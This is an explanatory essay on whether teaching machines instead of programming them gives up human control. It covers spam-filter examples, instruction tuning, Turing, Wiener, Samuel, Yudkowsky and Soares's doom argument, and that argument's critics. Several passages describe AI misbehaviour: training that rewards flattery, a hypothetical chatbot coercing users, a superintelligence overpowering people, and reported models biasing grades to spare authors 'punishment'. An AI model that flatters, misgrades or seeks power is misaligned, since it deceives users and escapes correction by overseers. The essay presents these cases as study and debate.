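# Does teaching machines instead of programming them give up human control?

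## What changes when a machine is taught rather than programmed

Most software follows instructions that a person wrote. In machine learning, people instead supply examples or a way of scoring results, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs match the examples or score well. The American public radio program The Takeaway asked in its May 2016 broadcast *What Happens When The Machines Don't Need Us Anymore*, "Are we relinquishing our power when we teach machines, instead of programming them?"

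In The World's *The advancement of A.I. has the potential to fundamentally change how we solve problems*, Jason Tanz, WIRED's editor-at-large, said the idea for his cover story on the end of code came from a conversation with Andy Rubin, one of the founders of Android. According to Tanz, Rubin looked forward to machine learning but was also a little sad about it. As a programmer, Rubin had loved writing instructions and having command over the result. Tanz said machine learning offered "a much more abstracted kind of control", since nobody could look inside the system and see how it worked. He did not expect coding to disappear soon, but he did expect people to gradually lose the outlook that goes with it, the belief that a person can take any program apart, understand the pieces and adjust them.

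The same interview included both the concern that programmers were losing control of their machines and the concern that a few companies had far too much control over them. Joshua Cooper Ramo, who writes about networks and power, said that the people who control the Google and Facebook algorithms arguably have more power than any group in history. Tanz added that a narrow group of builders might embed its own understanding of the world in the technology.

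Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this question in the first decades of computing. *The End of Programming*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, has since raised it more bluntly. It announces the end of "classical" computer science, in which a human turns an idea into a program by writing it.

### One spam filter, built two ways

A programmed system is a machine whose behaviour follows from rules that a person wrote explicitly. For example, a programmer can build a filter for junk mail from a single rule that treats any message containing the word "click" as spam. The programmer Paul Graham tried this on his own mail. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that the rule caught 79.7 per cent of the spam in his collection, with 1.2 per cent false positives, meaning innocent messages that the filter took for spam. Graham spent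 about six months writing rules of this kind. The last few per cent of spam was very hard to catch, and as he made the rules stricter, they stopped more innocent mail.

The other way starts from labelled examples. Take two features of a message: whether it contains "click" (x₁ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not) and whether it contains "offer" (x₂, likewise). Give each feature a weight, w₁ and w₂. The filter computes the probability that a message is spam as

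p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

This is the logistic function, which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1; Boyd-Graber, in *Stocastic Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, lists spam detection among its uses. (The full version has a third, constant term, which the example leaves out.) Nobody chooses the weights. They begin at zero, and after each example a fixed procedure changes them:

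new weight = old weight + learning rate × (correct label − p) × feature

A message arrives with both words in it, and a person has labelled it spam, so the correct label is 1. With both weights at 0, the sum is 0 and p is 0.50, no better than a coin toss. The error is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. With a learning rate of 1, each weight rises by 0.50. After this one step of training, the sum for the same message is 1 and p is 0.73. A second step on the same message would bring the weights to 0.77 and p to 0.82.

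Suppose instead that the next message is innocent and contains only "click". With both weights at 0.5, the filter gives it a 0.62 probability of being spam. The correct label is 0, so the weight on "click" drops to −0.12, while the weight on "offer" stays at 0.5. After two messages, the filter treats "click", which Graham's rule treated as proof of spam, as slight evidence that a message is innocent. Nobody chose this result, but it follows exactly from the two examples and the update formula.

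Slides from Bryn Mawr College set up the same kind of step for a program that judges whether a text is favourable. The example text is favourable and contains three words from a list of positive words and two from a list of negative ones. With all parameters starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, the step raises the weight on positive words to 0.15 and the weight on negative words to 0.10. Negative words now count towards a favourable verdict, a rule no programmer would have written. More examples will normally pull that weight below zero, but until then it reflects only what the training happened to contain.

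People still write much of a machine-learning system. Slides from Stanford University list four components of a learned classifier: the features, the function that turns them into a probability, an objective, and an algorithm that improves the objective. People choose all four and write them in ordinary code. In the example, a person also supplied the labels, the learning rate and the starting point. The only part nobody wrote is the resulting behaviour, which here is the pair of numbers 0.5 and 0.5.

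A learned system is a machine whose behaviour follows from numbers set by training on examples or rewards. Training automatically adjusts these numbers, called parameters or weights, so that the system scores better on an objective. The objective may differ from what the makers want. Graham thought that for most users losing a legitimate message was an order of magnitude worse than receiving a piece of spam, but the update formula above treats the two errors alike. A maker who agrees with Graham has to build that difference into the procedure.

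Graham did so when he gave up on rules and built a filter that learned. It learned by counting words, not by taking small steps of the kind described above. He collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, counted how often each word occurred in each group, and used the counts to calculate a spam probability for every word. For each new message, the filter combined the probabilities of the fifteen words that gave the strongest evidence either way, and treated the message as spam if the result was above 0.9. To protect legitimate mail, he doubled all the word counts from that group, a correction he found by trial and error. In a narrow test on his own mailbox, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. It also found evidence he had not thought of. The string "ff0000", the code for bright red in a web page, was as good a sign of spam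 as any pornographic term.

The learned filter was also easier to understand than the usual hand-made filters. Rule-based filters of the time gave a message points for suspicious features. Graham objected that nobody, including the developer, knew what a point meant, whereas a probability of 0.97 for a word has a plain meaning. When his filter weighed a message, he could list the fifteen words it used and their probabilities, and he could see that "enter" had misled it. So teaching a machine does not by itself make it opaque, in the sense that people can see its parameters but cannot say why it gives an output. Learned systems can be quite transparent when they are small, but become harder to explain as they get larger.

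### From two weights to a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents in unusual detail how such models are made, because the team released its training data, code and logs along with six finished models. The largest has about 379 billion parameters, compared with the spam filter's two.

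Its first stage is pre-training. The procedure shows the model a stretch of text, compares the probabilities it gives for the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, much as in the filter. No one has to label anything, because the correct answer is the next token in the text. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens this way. A person reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 96,000 years to read that much, so the people who trained the model cannot have read it all. They chose the text by source and by rule, and generated about 10 trillion tokens of it synthetically.

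Pre-training produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a base model. It has absorbed a great deal about language and the world, but it has been trained only to continue text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their team at OpenAI tried to close this gap with two further kinds of training, which the field widely adopted.

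The team hired 40 contractors. For about 13,000 prompts, the training set held demonstrations of the answer a good assistant would give, and the language model trained on these as further text to imitate. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers. The researchers used these rankings to train a second system, a reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. They then adjusted the language model so that its answers to another 31,000 prompts scored highly with the reward model. No human judged the answers in that last stage, and because the reward model had learned its standard of a good answer from the rankings, nobody had written that standard down either.

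About 85 per cent of the time, the contractors preferred the largest resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size but had not had the further training. The model also sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its further training contained very few of them. How a learned system behaves on cases that were not in its training is called generalisation, and here it went as the makers hoped. The model still made up facts and missed false premises in questions. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

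Tasks with checkable answers allow a third kind of training. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes it for mathematics and for instructions where a program can check whether the model complied. A function checks the answer, and the model receives a fixed reward if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The standard is again a rule that somebody wrote, and anyone who reads code can read it. But the rule covers only the result, and the model reaches a correct answer by whatever method the adjustments happened to favour.

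Current developers mix these methods. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained separate versions for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each version acted in a test environment while a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the versions into one set of weights, tested the result, and used demonstrations to fill the gaps that the tests exposed. Long training on extended tasks made the team's small models prone to repeating themselves endlessly. A programmer would look for the faulty line in a looping program, but the K2 Team collected examples of the loops, paired them as better and worse outputs, and ran a short further round of training on the pairs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers normally alternate between training and tests until the results meet their specifications.

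### What it means to be in control

Whether people who teach machines instead of programming them have lost control depends on what control they had before. Most writers on the subject never define control, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and "reliably achieve those goals". A goal is a state of the world, or any of several states, that someone desires. It must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise by wishing for it. Achieving a goal by luck does not count either, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning.

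The definition separates whoever sets the goal from the system that serves it. For example, a person may set the goal of keeping an office at 20 degrees, and the thermostat and heating are the system. Chin and colleagues then give four conditions for being in control.

The person or group must be able to set goals and to replace them when they fail or stop making sense. The system must be able to sense, decide and intervene in a working loop. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heating on or off. The system also needs enough capacity to respond to whatever happens in its surroundings, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heating system lacks this capacity if its heater is too weak for a blizzard or its thermostat takes only one reading a year. Lastly, if parts of the system have their own goals, those goals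 must align well enough with the main one. A delivery company, for example, depends on drivers who want to deliver the parcels, at least during working hours.

Control in this sense comes in degrees. Chin and colleagues hold that absolute control is impossible for anyone, because every loop can fail and no system can counter every disturbance. They also tie control to a particular party and a particular level. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the flock without controlling each sheep. This makes the 2016 interview somewhat less strange, because Google's management might be in control of the company's goals while one of its engineers cannot explain an individual search result.

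The definition can be applied to the spam filter, where the goal is an inbox with no junk and no lost letters. The rule about "click" does exactly what its author wrote, so alignment is hardly a problem, but it has very little capacity and becomes useless once spammers drop the word. Graham's learned filter had more capacity. When spammers misspelled a word to get past the rules, the filter soon learned to treat the new spelling as strong evidence of spam, without anyone writing new code. Chin and colleagues describe a general trade-off of this kind, in which freedom of action helps a subsystem cope with surprises but makes it harder to keep aligned. By their definition, teaching can increase people's control over the outcome while reducing their control over the steps, which Rubin might not have expected.

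Two people can accept this definition and still disagree over whether the maker of a language model is in control, because what counts as "reliably" depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. The definition also leaves out control over the machine itself, which is what many writers mean by control. Some hold that nobody ever had that kind of control to lose.

### Four abilities

Much of the disagreement comes from packing several things into the one word. It is useful to separate four abilities that a maker or user might have. The division is this reference's own and does not come from Chin and colleagues:

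- to say what the machine shall do
- to foresee what it will do
- to find out why it did what it did
- to change it in time, before a fault does serious harm.

Instead of writing rules for each case, a person teaching a machine guides it with labels, demonstrations, rankings and checkers. Teaching is less precise than programming but works for more tasks, because people can recognise a good answer long before they can write a rule for producing one. Graham could not have written a rule about "ff0000" because he did not know it mattered.

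How well people can foresee a system's behaviour depends heavily on its size. The two-weight filter can receive only four kinds of message, those containing neither word, only the first, only the second, or both. After the first training step it gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.73. A list that short covers its whole behaviour, whether its weights were learned or set by hand. The largest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so there are about 63 billion possible inputs just two tokens long, and its later training used texts of up to 512,000 tokens. Nobody will list its response to every input, so its makers have to predict its behaviour from samples or from some understanding of how it works.

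Rubin's remark about the head and the brain was about finding out why a system behaves as it does. Graham could do this for his filter, word by word. The K2 Team could name the kind of training that had made its models loop, but this explains only how the fault arose, not which of the billions of parameters produce a loop or how they do so.

A taught machine can be quick to change even when it is hard to explain. Graham proposed giving every user two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that each correction would feed straight into the filter. With large models, a change can take longer and affect other abilities. Post-training the largest K2-Horizon model took 13.3 days of running time. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on human preferences lowered their model's scores on several public language tests, and they had to mix in some of the original pre-training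 to recover most of the loss. Editing one line of a program can also break something elsewhere, but the programmer can read the line that was changed.

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Graham could explain afterwards what he had been unable to foresee, and the K2 Team could train against a fault without tracing it to particular weights. Chin and colleagues require the ability to set goals and to intervene, and enough foresight to make the result reliable. They do not require explanation, and their shepherd does without it. Rubin, however, saw explanation as a large part of what command over a machine had meant.

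## The case that teaching gives up control

Turing, who favoured teaching machines, gave an early statement of this case in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and then considered how to build one that could. He guessed that it would need a store of about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed to program something simple, like a child's mind, and then educate it.

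Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He added that the teacher may still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Of the four abilities, then, the teacher loses most of the power to find out why the machine acted as it did, but keeps part of the power to foresee what it will do.

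Turing thought some readers would find a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules ought to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, and that seems to leave no room for the rules to change. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In the spam filter, for example, the update formula stays fixed while the weights change with every message.

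### Many ways to satisfy the teacher

Turing described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that satisfies the teacher. His example of a search was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and work upwards, or pick numbers at random until one fits. The only answer is 81, but Turing thought teaching probably has "a very large number of satisfactory solutions", so a random search should find one fairly soon.

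Turing found it convenient that many different solutions could satisfy the teacher. People who think that teaching gives up control see this as a large part of the problem, because a satisfied teacher does not know which solution the machine has learned. Many different learned systems can fit the same training equally well but behave differently outside it, which is called underspecification.

The two-weight filter shows how teaching can give up control. Suppose every spam message in the training mail contains both "click" and "offer", and every innocent message contains neither. A filter with weights of 2 for "click" and −1 for "offer" gives each spam message a sum of 1, and so does a filter with the weights swapped. The two filters perform identically on the training mail. But when a new message contains only "click", the first filter gives it a 0.88 probability of being spam and the second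 gives it 0.27.

More mail of the same kind would not help, because each spam message moves both weights by the same amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged. How the filter treats "click" on its own therefore depends on the starting weights, not the teacher's examples. Anyone can spot the difference here by reading two weights or sending the filter a test message, but with billions of weights and endless possible messages, people may not know where to look.

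Turing also warned that learned processes never give completely certain results, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt". A teacher who wants to be able to correct a machine later must accept some doubt about what it will do now. A programmer can correct a program without accepting that doubt, because the old rule and the one that replaces it can both be exact.

### How much a reward can tell a machine

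Teachers often use rewards and punishments, and Turing had taught a simple machine a few things that way. He pointed out that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

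A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. A yes-or-no judgement therefore carries at most one bit, and 100,000 such judgements carry at most 100,000 bits. A modern model with 7 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, holds 112 billion bits, more than a million for every bit the judgements can carry.

In practice the judgements often carry less information. If the teacher approves of 99 answers in every 100, each approval is easy to predict, and a judgement carries about 0.08 bits on average. The 100,000 judgements then carry roughly 8,000 bits in total. Rankings carry more. Four answers can be put in 24 different orders, so ranking them carries up to 4.6 bits. If the contractors of Ouyang and colleagues had ranked four answers for each of their 33,000 prompts, the total would have been at most about 150,000 bits. By this argument, the people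 who reward a large model cannot have chosen most of what its parameters contain.

The comparison is weaker than it seems, because many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the two-weight filter stores each weight in 16 bits and blocks a message whenever the probability of spam is above 0.5. Its parameters hold 32 bits, but only six patterns of verdict are possible across the four kinds of message it can receive. Three yes-or-no judgements, on a message with only "click", one with only "offer" and one with both, settle every verdict. Most of the 32 bits therefore make no difference to what the filter blocks. Large models may have a lot of this redundancy too, so a teacher need not fix every parameter to fix the behaviour that matters.

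Turing, too, proposed to supplement rewards and punishments, in his case with "unemotional" channels for telling the machine things without rewarding or punishing it. The teacher would first use rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, then mostly give orders. In his example, the machine has accepted that everything the teacher says is true. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine infers that it should do its homework, and it is built so that it then starts.

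Ouyang and colleagues similarly used rankings to train a model to follow instructions. A written instruction can carry far more than one bit. With K2-Horizon's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, a twenty-token instruction could carry up to about 360 bits, although ordinary sentences carry much less because they are predictable.

Most of the information in a language model comes from pre-training. If each of the 15.1 trillion tokens that went into the largest K2-Horizon model supplied just one bit, the total would be more than twice what its 379 billion parameters can hold at 16 bits each. The text therefore contains plenty of information to shape the model. Someone who thinks control has gone can reply that this text is not an instruction from the teacher, since nobody has read more than a tiny part of it. That is fair, but it supports a more modest claim than the raw comparison of bits does,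 namely that the makers' own judgements fix some of the model's behaviour, while much of the rest comes from material they chose only in bulk.

### Wiener and the machine that beat its programmer

Ten years after Turing's paper, the mathematician Norbert Wiener made the loss of control his main subject. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce things people have not put into it. Many people denied this and concluded that people could always interfere with a machine. Wiener's main example against them was a program that played checkers.

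The simplest game-playing machines assign fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move. They score each legal move and play the one with the highest score. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have best matched the winning ones, and uses those weights when it resumes play. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disputed this conclusion in the same journal that year.

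The checkers machine is rather weak evidence that people lose control. Its programmer chose the factors it weighed, and Wiener admitted that this list was rigid. If the programmer wanted a machine that won at checkers, teaching it served that goal better than choosing the weights himself would have. He therefore had more control over the result by Chin and colleagues' definition, but he could no longer foresee the machine's moves or the strategy behind them.

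Wiener's argument about time is stronger, and it holds even if people can eventually understand anything they build, which he was willing to grant. They may take longer to understand a machine than it takes to finish its work, so their criticism may come too late to be useful. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

An off switch does not solve this problem on its own, because operators who cannot tell what a machine is doing do not know when to use it. Wiener used the example of locomotor ataxia, an illness in which patients have working muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel what position their body is in. The operators are in much the same situation, since they can intervene but cannot sense, in the terms of Chin and colleagues.

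Understanding a machine too late does the most harm when the machine has the wrong objective. Wiener imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He also recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire.

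Programmed machines can also act too fast or pursue a badly chosen objective. Wiener's example of a factory that makes bottles until its owner is bankrupt requires no learning, since an ordinary program can maximise output. He also thought that automata that did not learn were probably already in use in push-button warfare. Learning makes the danger worse because the designer and operator lose "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions. A programmer who wrote the factory's rule could reread it and notice that it contains no limit, whereas operators of a learning machine have less to read and so get less warning.

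### Grown, not crafted

The best-known recent version of the case is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who oppose the book's position, wrote that it comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom.

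Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted", and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that they are "grown more than they are built". Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that "grown" means nobody can look at a model's billions of finished numbers and tell what behaviour they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

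In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare large language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also contained many numbers, but its engineers could have explained exactly what each one meant and roughly what changing it would do. No one can do that for a large language model. A person may know every weight and every training step and still be unable to explain an output, much as a person could know the physics of every atom in a car's gears without understanding how the gears work together.

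Researchers can sometimes trace an error. The supplement describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce, which examined a small language model that wrongly treated 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Some of the numbers most active inside the model as it answered were linked to dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September, and in dates and verses 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that fixing the same error in a five-line program would have been trivial.

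The other half of the book's argument is that people do not get what they train for. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, also from the supplement, gives the example of a machine trained to paint a barn red. The finished machine may be disposed to paint barns, but it may equally be disposed to move its arm smoothly, seek approving looks or produce bright colours. All of these motives result in a red barn, but they lead to different behaviour once the barn is finished. They are another case of Turing's large number of satisfactory solutions.

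Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring without producing animals that set out to have them. Their *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts without planning for winter because an instinct to hoard was easier to evolve than a brain that understands seasons. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives a human example. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to energy-rich food, but their descendants gained new options and invented sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the taste without providing energy.

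Yudkowsky and Soares think training works similarly, strengthening whatever most easily improves the score, and that a high score is often consistent with more than one aim. For instance, a user may approve of an answer because it really helped or only because it persuaded them that it had. They suspect that chatbots flatter people because training rewarded flattery, and researchers have now run experiments on this question. In his Astral Codex Ten review of their book, Scott Alexander retells its story of Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. Once Mink is powerful enough, it might cage people and force them to chat, replace them with artificial partners that are easier to please, or turn out to prefer angry partners for reasons no one could have predicted.

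The book's main concern is superintelligence, a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Wiener's problem of speed would be extreme with such a machine. As Kraus summarises the argument, computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, so machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

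### The argument in four premises

Turing, Wiener and the two authors of the book differ in tone and in what they fear, but their arguments fit together. The case that teaching gives up control can be put as four premises:

1. **Opacity.** People can see the parameters of a large learned system but cannot say why it gives an output.
2. **Underspecification.** Many different learned systems fit the same training equally well and differ elsewhere.
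3. **Unforeseen generalisation.** In conditions unlike its training, a learned system sometimes behaves in ways that its makers neither predicted nor wanted.
4. **Speed.** The system can act faster than people can understand what it is doing and correct it.

Each premise adds something to the conclusion:

| Premises | What follows |
|---|---|
| Opacity | People cannot find out why the system gave a particular output. |
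| Opacity and underspecification | Good results in training do not tell the makers which of many possible systems they have. |
| Opacity, underspecification and unforeseen generalisation | The makers cannot reliably foresee what the system will do in new conditions. |
| All four | The makers cannot count on correcting a harmful mistake in time. |

People can have a good deal of control over a system that is merely opaque. The shepherd described by Chin and colleagues doesn't need to know how a dog's brain works. Underspecification is harmless as long as people can read the parameters, as they can in a filter with two weights. It becomes serious when the system is also opaque, because then the makers can't tell from the training results or by inspection which system they have.

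Even then, the systems that fit the training might all behave acceptably elsewhere. Underspecification implies that they differ, but not that the differences are bad. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, were pleasantly surprised when their model followed instructions in other languages. The case therefore needs unforeseen generalisation as a separate premise, and only evidence about actual systems can show how often it happens and how much harm it does. The barn and squirrel examples make the premise plausible but don't establish either.

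Speed matters more in some jobs than in others. If a spam filter misjudges an email, the email can sit in a folder until its owner finds it, but a machine that launches missiles leaves no time to catch a mistake. If all four premises hold, people who use a learned system for fast, irreversible work in unfamiliar conditions cannot reliably achieve their goals with it, so they are not in control as Chin and colleagues define it. They might be well in control of the same system if the work were slow and familiar and they could undo the results.

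### From lost foresight to catastrophe

None of the four premises is about extinction. To get from "the makers cannot foresee everything the machine will do" to "everyone will die", Yudkowsky and Soares need several further claims: that the machine will pursue goals of its own with some persistence, that those goals will conflict with human survival, that the machine will be able to overpower everyone who resists, and that people will have no chance to learn from a smaller failure first. They argue for most of these claims in their book, but critics dispute all of them.

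Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects to the claim about goals, arguing that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want anything. The reviewer later added evidence for the other side, from an Anthropic report about models that graded transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 per cent of the time when a negative grade would bring the transcript's author "punishment", but 3 per cent of the time when a positive grade would. The reviewer took this as a hint that models may be starting to want things, though a model that has learned from human writing may avoid causing punishment simply because people in that writing do.

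Kraus doubts that the comparison with evolution supports the claim that the machine's goals will be hostile to people. No engineer supervised evolution, paused it, ran clever test cases or changed the process when the results looked wrong. AI companies can do all of that, and they also have laws to obey and customers to satisfy. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), goes further and suggests that growing a machine might make it less alien. The most capable systems learn from text that people wrote, and when they have acted badly, their motives have usually been easy to recognise. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that the worry about alien drives is serious. He is less pessimistic because he thinks people don't need machines whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue to the extreme, especially while AI's abilities are still intermediate.

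A machine with bad goals would also have to overcome human resistance to take control. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power, and that the book's takeover story depends on many weaknesses that people could fix. Companies could guard their models' weights better, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and other AI systems could watch for signs of trouble. These measures would not stop every conceivable superintelligence, but the book has to show that they would fail. Being unable to predict what a machine will do is not enough to show that.

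The disagreement over learning from smaller failures may be the most important one. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that humanity gets only one real attempt, because a system that people can safely test is necessarily unlike one that could kill them. They compare this to sending a probe to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Collier replies that their argument assumes a sudden jump in ability, which their book barely defends. If progress is gradual, Collier argues, each system resembles the last one and people can correct mistakes as they go. Yudkowsky has answered that his argument does not need a sudden jump. In the exchange over *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defender of the book argues similarly that the "It" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world, and that some system must be the first of that kind, however gradual the progress.

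Both sides are partly right, because gradual progress does not remove the first dangerous attempt but can make its outcome much less uncertain. How much it helps depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. The philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar question in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Defenders of the book say that present safety work is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that safety work will be insufficient, even counting what people might achieve with help from more capable AI.

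Each further claim that the argument depends on lowers the probability of its conclusion, even if every claim looks likely. If each of the four claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent, which is far from certain but still alarming. Alexander puts the authors' estimate of catastrophe at around 95 to 99 per cent and his own below 25 per cent. MacAskill has given 1 to 10 per cent. Both take the danger seriously, and Kraus considers even a small chance of extinction too high. A reader can therefore reject the book's certainty and still think that the loss of foresight calls for a great deal of caution.

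Collier also notes that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected disaster even though he assumed people would write advanced AI by hand. He argued then that a machine that rapidly improved itself would undergo a sudden and extreme change of values. If that argument is sound, a programmed superintelligence would be as dangerous as a taught one.

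## The case that the teacher keeps control

The oldest argument that the teacher keeps control dates from 1843, a century before the electronic computer. That year Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every machine, its maker can hardly lose control to it, because everything it does follows from an order somebody gave.

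Arthur Samuel extended the argument to machines that learn. Wiener had claimed that such machines escape their makers' control, using checkers as his main example, and Samuel had written the best-known checkers program. Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* has an extract. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also wrote.

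### What Samuel put into his checkers program

Samuel described the program in a 1959 paper. The program chose a move by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it could reach, using weighted features of the kind Wiener described. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, but he did not set their weights.

To find the weights, the program scored a position in two ways, directly and by looking ahead and working back from the positions that followed. Looking ahead usually gives the better score because it accounts for what happens next. If the direct score was 4 and the look-ahead score was 7, the program had undervalued the position. It then gave more weight to features that tended to appear in undervalued positions. The program did this while playing against a second version of itself with fixed weights, and when the learning version won, the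 other version copied its weights. Samuel reported that 8 or 10 hours of machine play could be enough for a program to play better than the person who wrote it. Wiener agreed that a machine could do this, but he and Samuel disagreed about what it meant.

Samuel kept control of one part of the scoring by giving the advantage in pieces a large weight that learning could not change. Without a fixed weight like this, the program could have made its two scores agree by giving every position the same score, which would have been useless. Its play still sometimes got worse during long sessions against itself, and Samuel got it improving again by setting the largest weight to zero. He had not foreseen the decline from the rules he had written, but he noticed it and could correct it.

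His argument against Wiener conflates two claims. The first is that the program, its starting weights and the games it plays determine every move it makes. This is true of any computer that works properly, whether people program it or teach it. The second is that the moves therefore carry out the programmer's intentions. This does not follow, because a person can supply everything that determines a result without knowing the result. For example, anyone who writes a short program to list the prime numbers has supplied everything it needs to find the thousandth, but few programmers could say beforehand that it is 7,919.

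Turing had already made this point against Lovelace in his 1950 paper. He said that machines often took him by surprise, and that people who thought this impossible were assuming that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. According to the subheading of Wiener's article, learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". This can be true even if everything a machine produces comes from what was put into it.

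Samuel's argument is stronger when it concerns the machine's overall aim. His program tried to win at checkers because he had built it to, and it never pursued any other goal. But his phrase "subsidiary intentions" covers the weight on some feature of a checkers board, and would also cover a plan to win Wiener's war game by sacrificing the country, because both follow from the programmer's aim by the programmer's rules. Tracing a plan back to the programmer does not show that the programmer would have wanted it. Even the tracing is harder with a language model, since most of its training text came from writers who had no part in building it.

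Samuel still held his view when he later commented on an older paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 statement that the dangers of machines are only those of human stupidity and shortcomings in material form. Samuel thought this remained true although computers had become far more complex, and he complained about people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He was sensible about where the blame belongs, but people can lose control of things through their own stupidity.

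### Teaching as a kind of programming

Most programmers expect to be able to make a large program work, even though they cannot list everything it will do. In *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (2017), Simard, Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft argued that people who teach machines could come to expect the same, because teaching is a form of programming. Research on machine learning tries to improve the learning algorithm, whereas their subject, machine teaching, tries to make the teacher more productive.

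Programmers and teachers both want a function that returns the right output for each input. A programmer writes code, and a compiler turns it into instructions the computer can run. A teacher supplies labels, features and constraints (for example, that the zip code comes after the state in an address), and a learning algorithm turns them into weights. Simard and colleagues therefore describe learning algorithms as "compilers". Debugging is similar too. After inspecting a fault, a programmer edits the code, compiles it and tests it, while a teacher adds or corrects some knowledge, trains the system and tests it.

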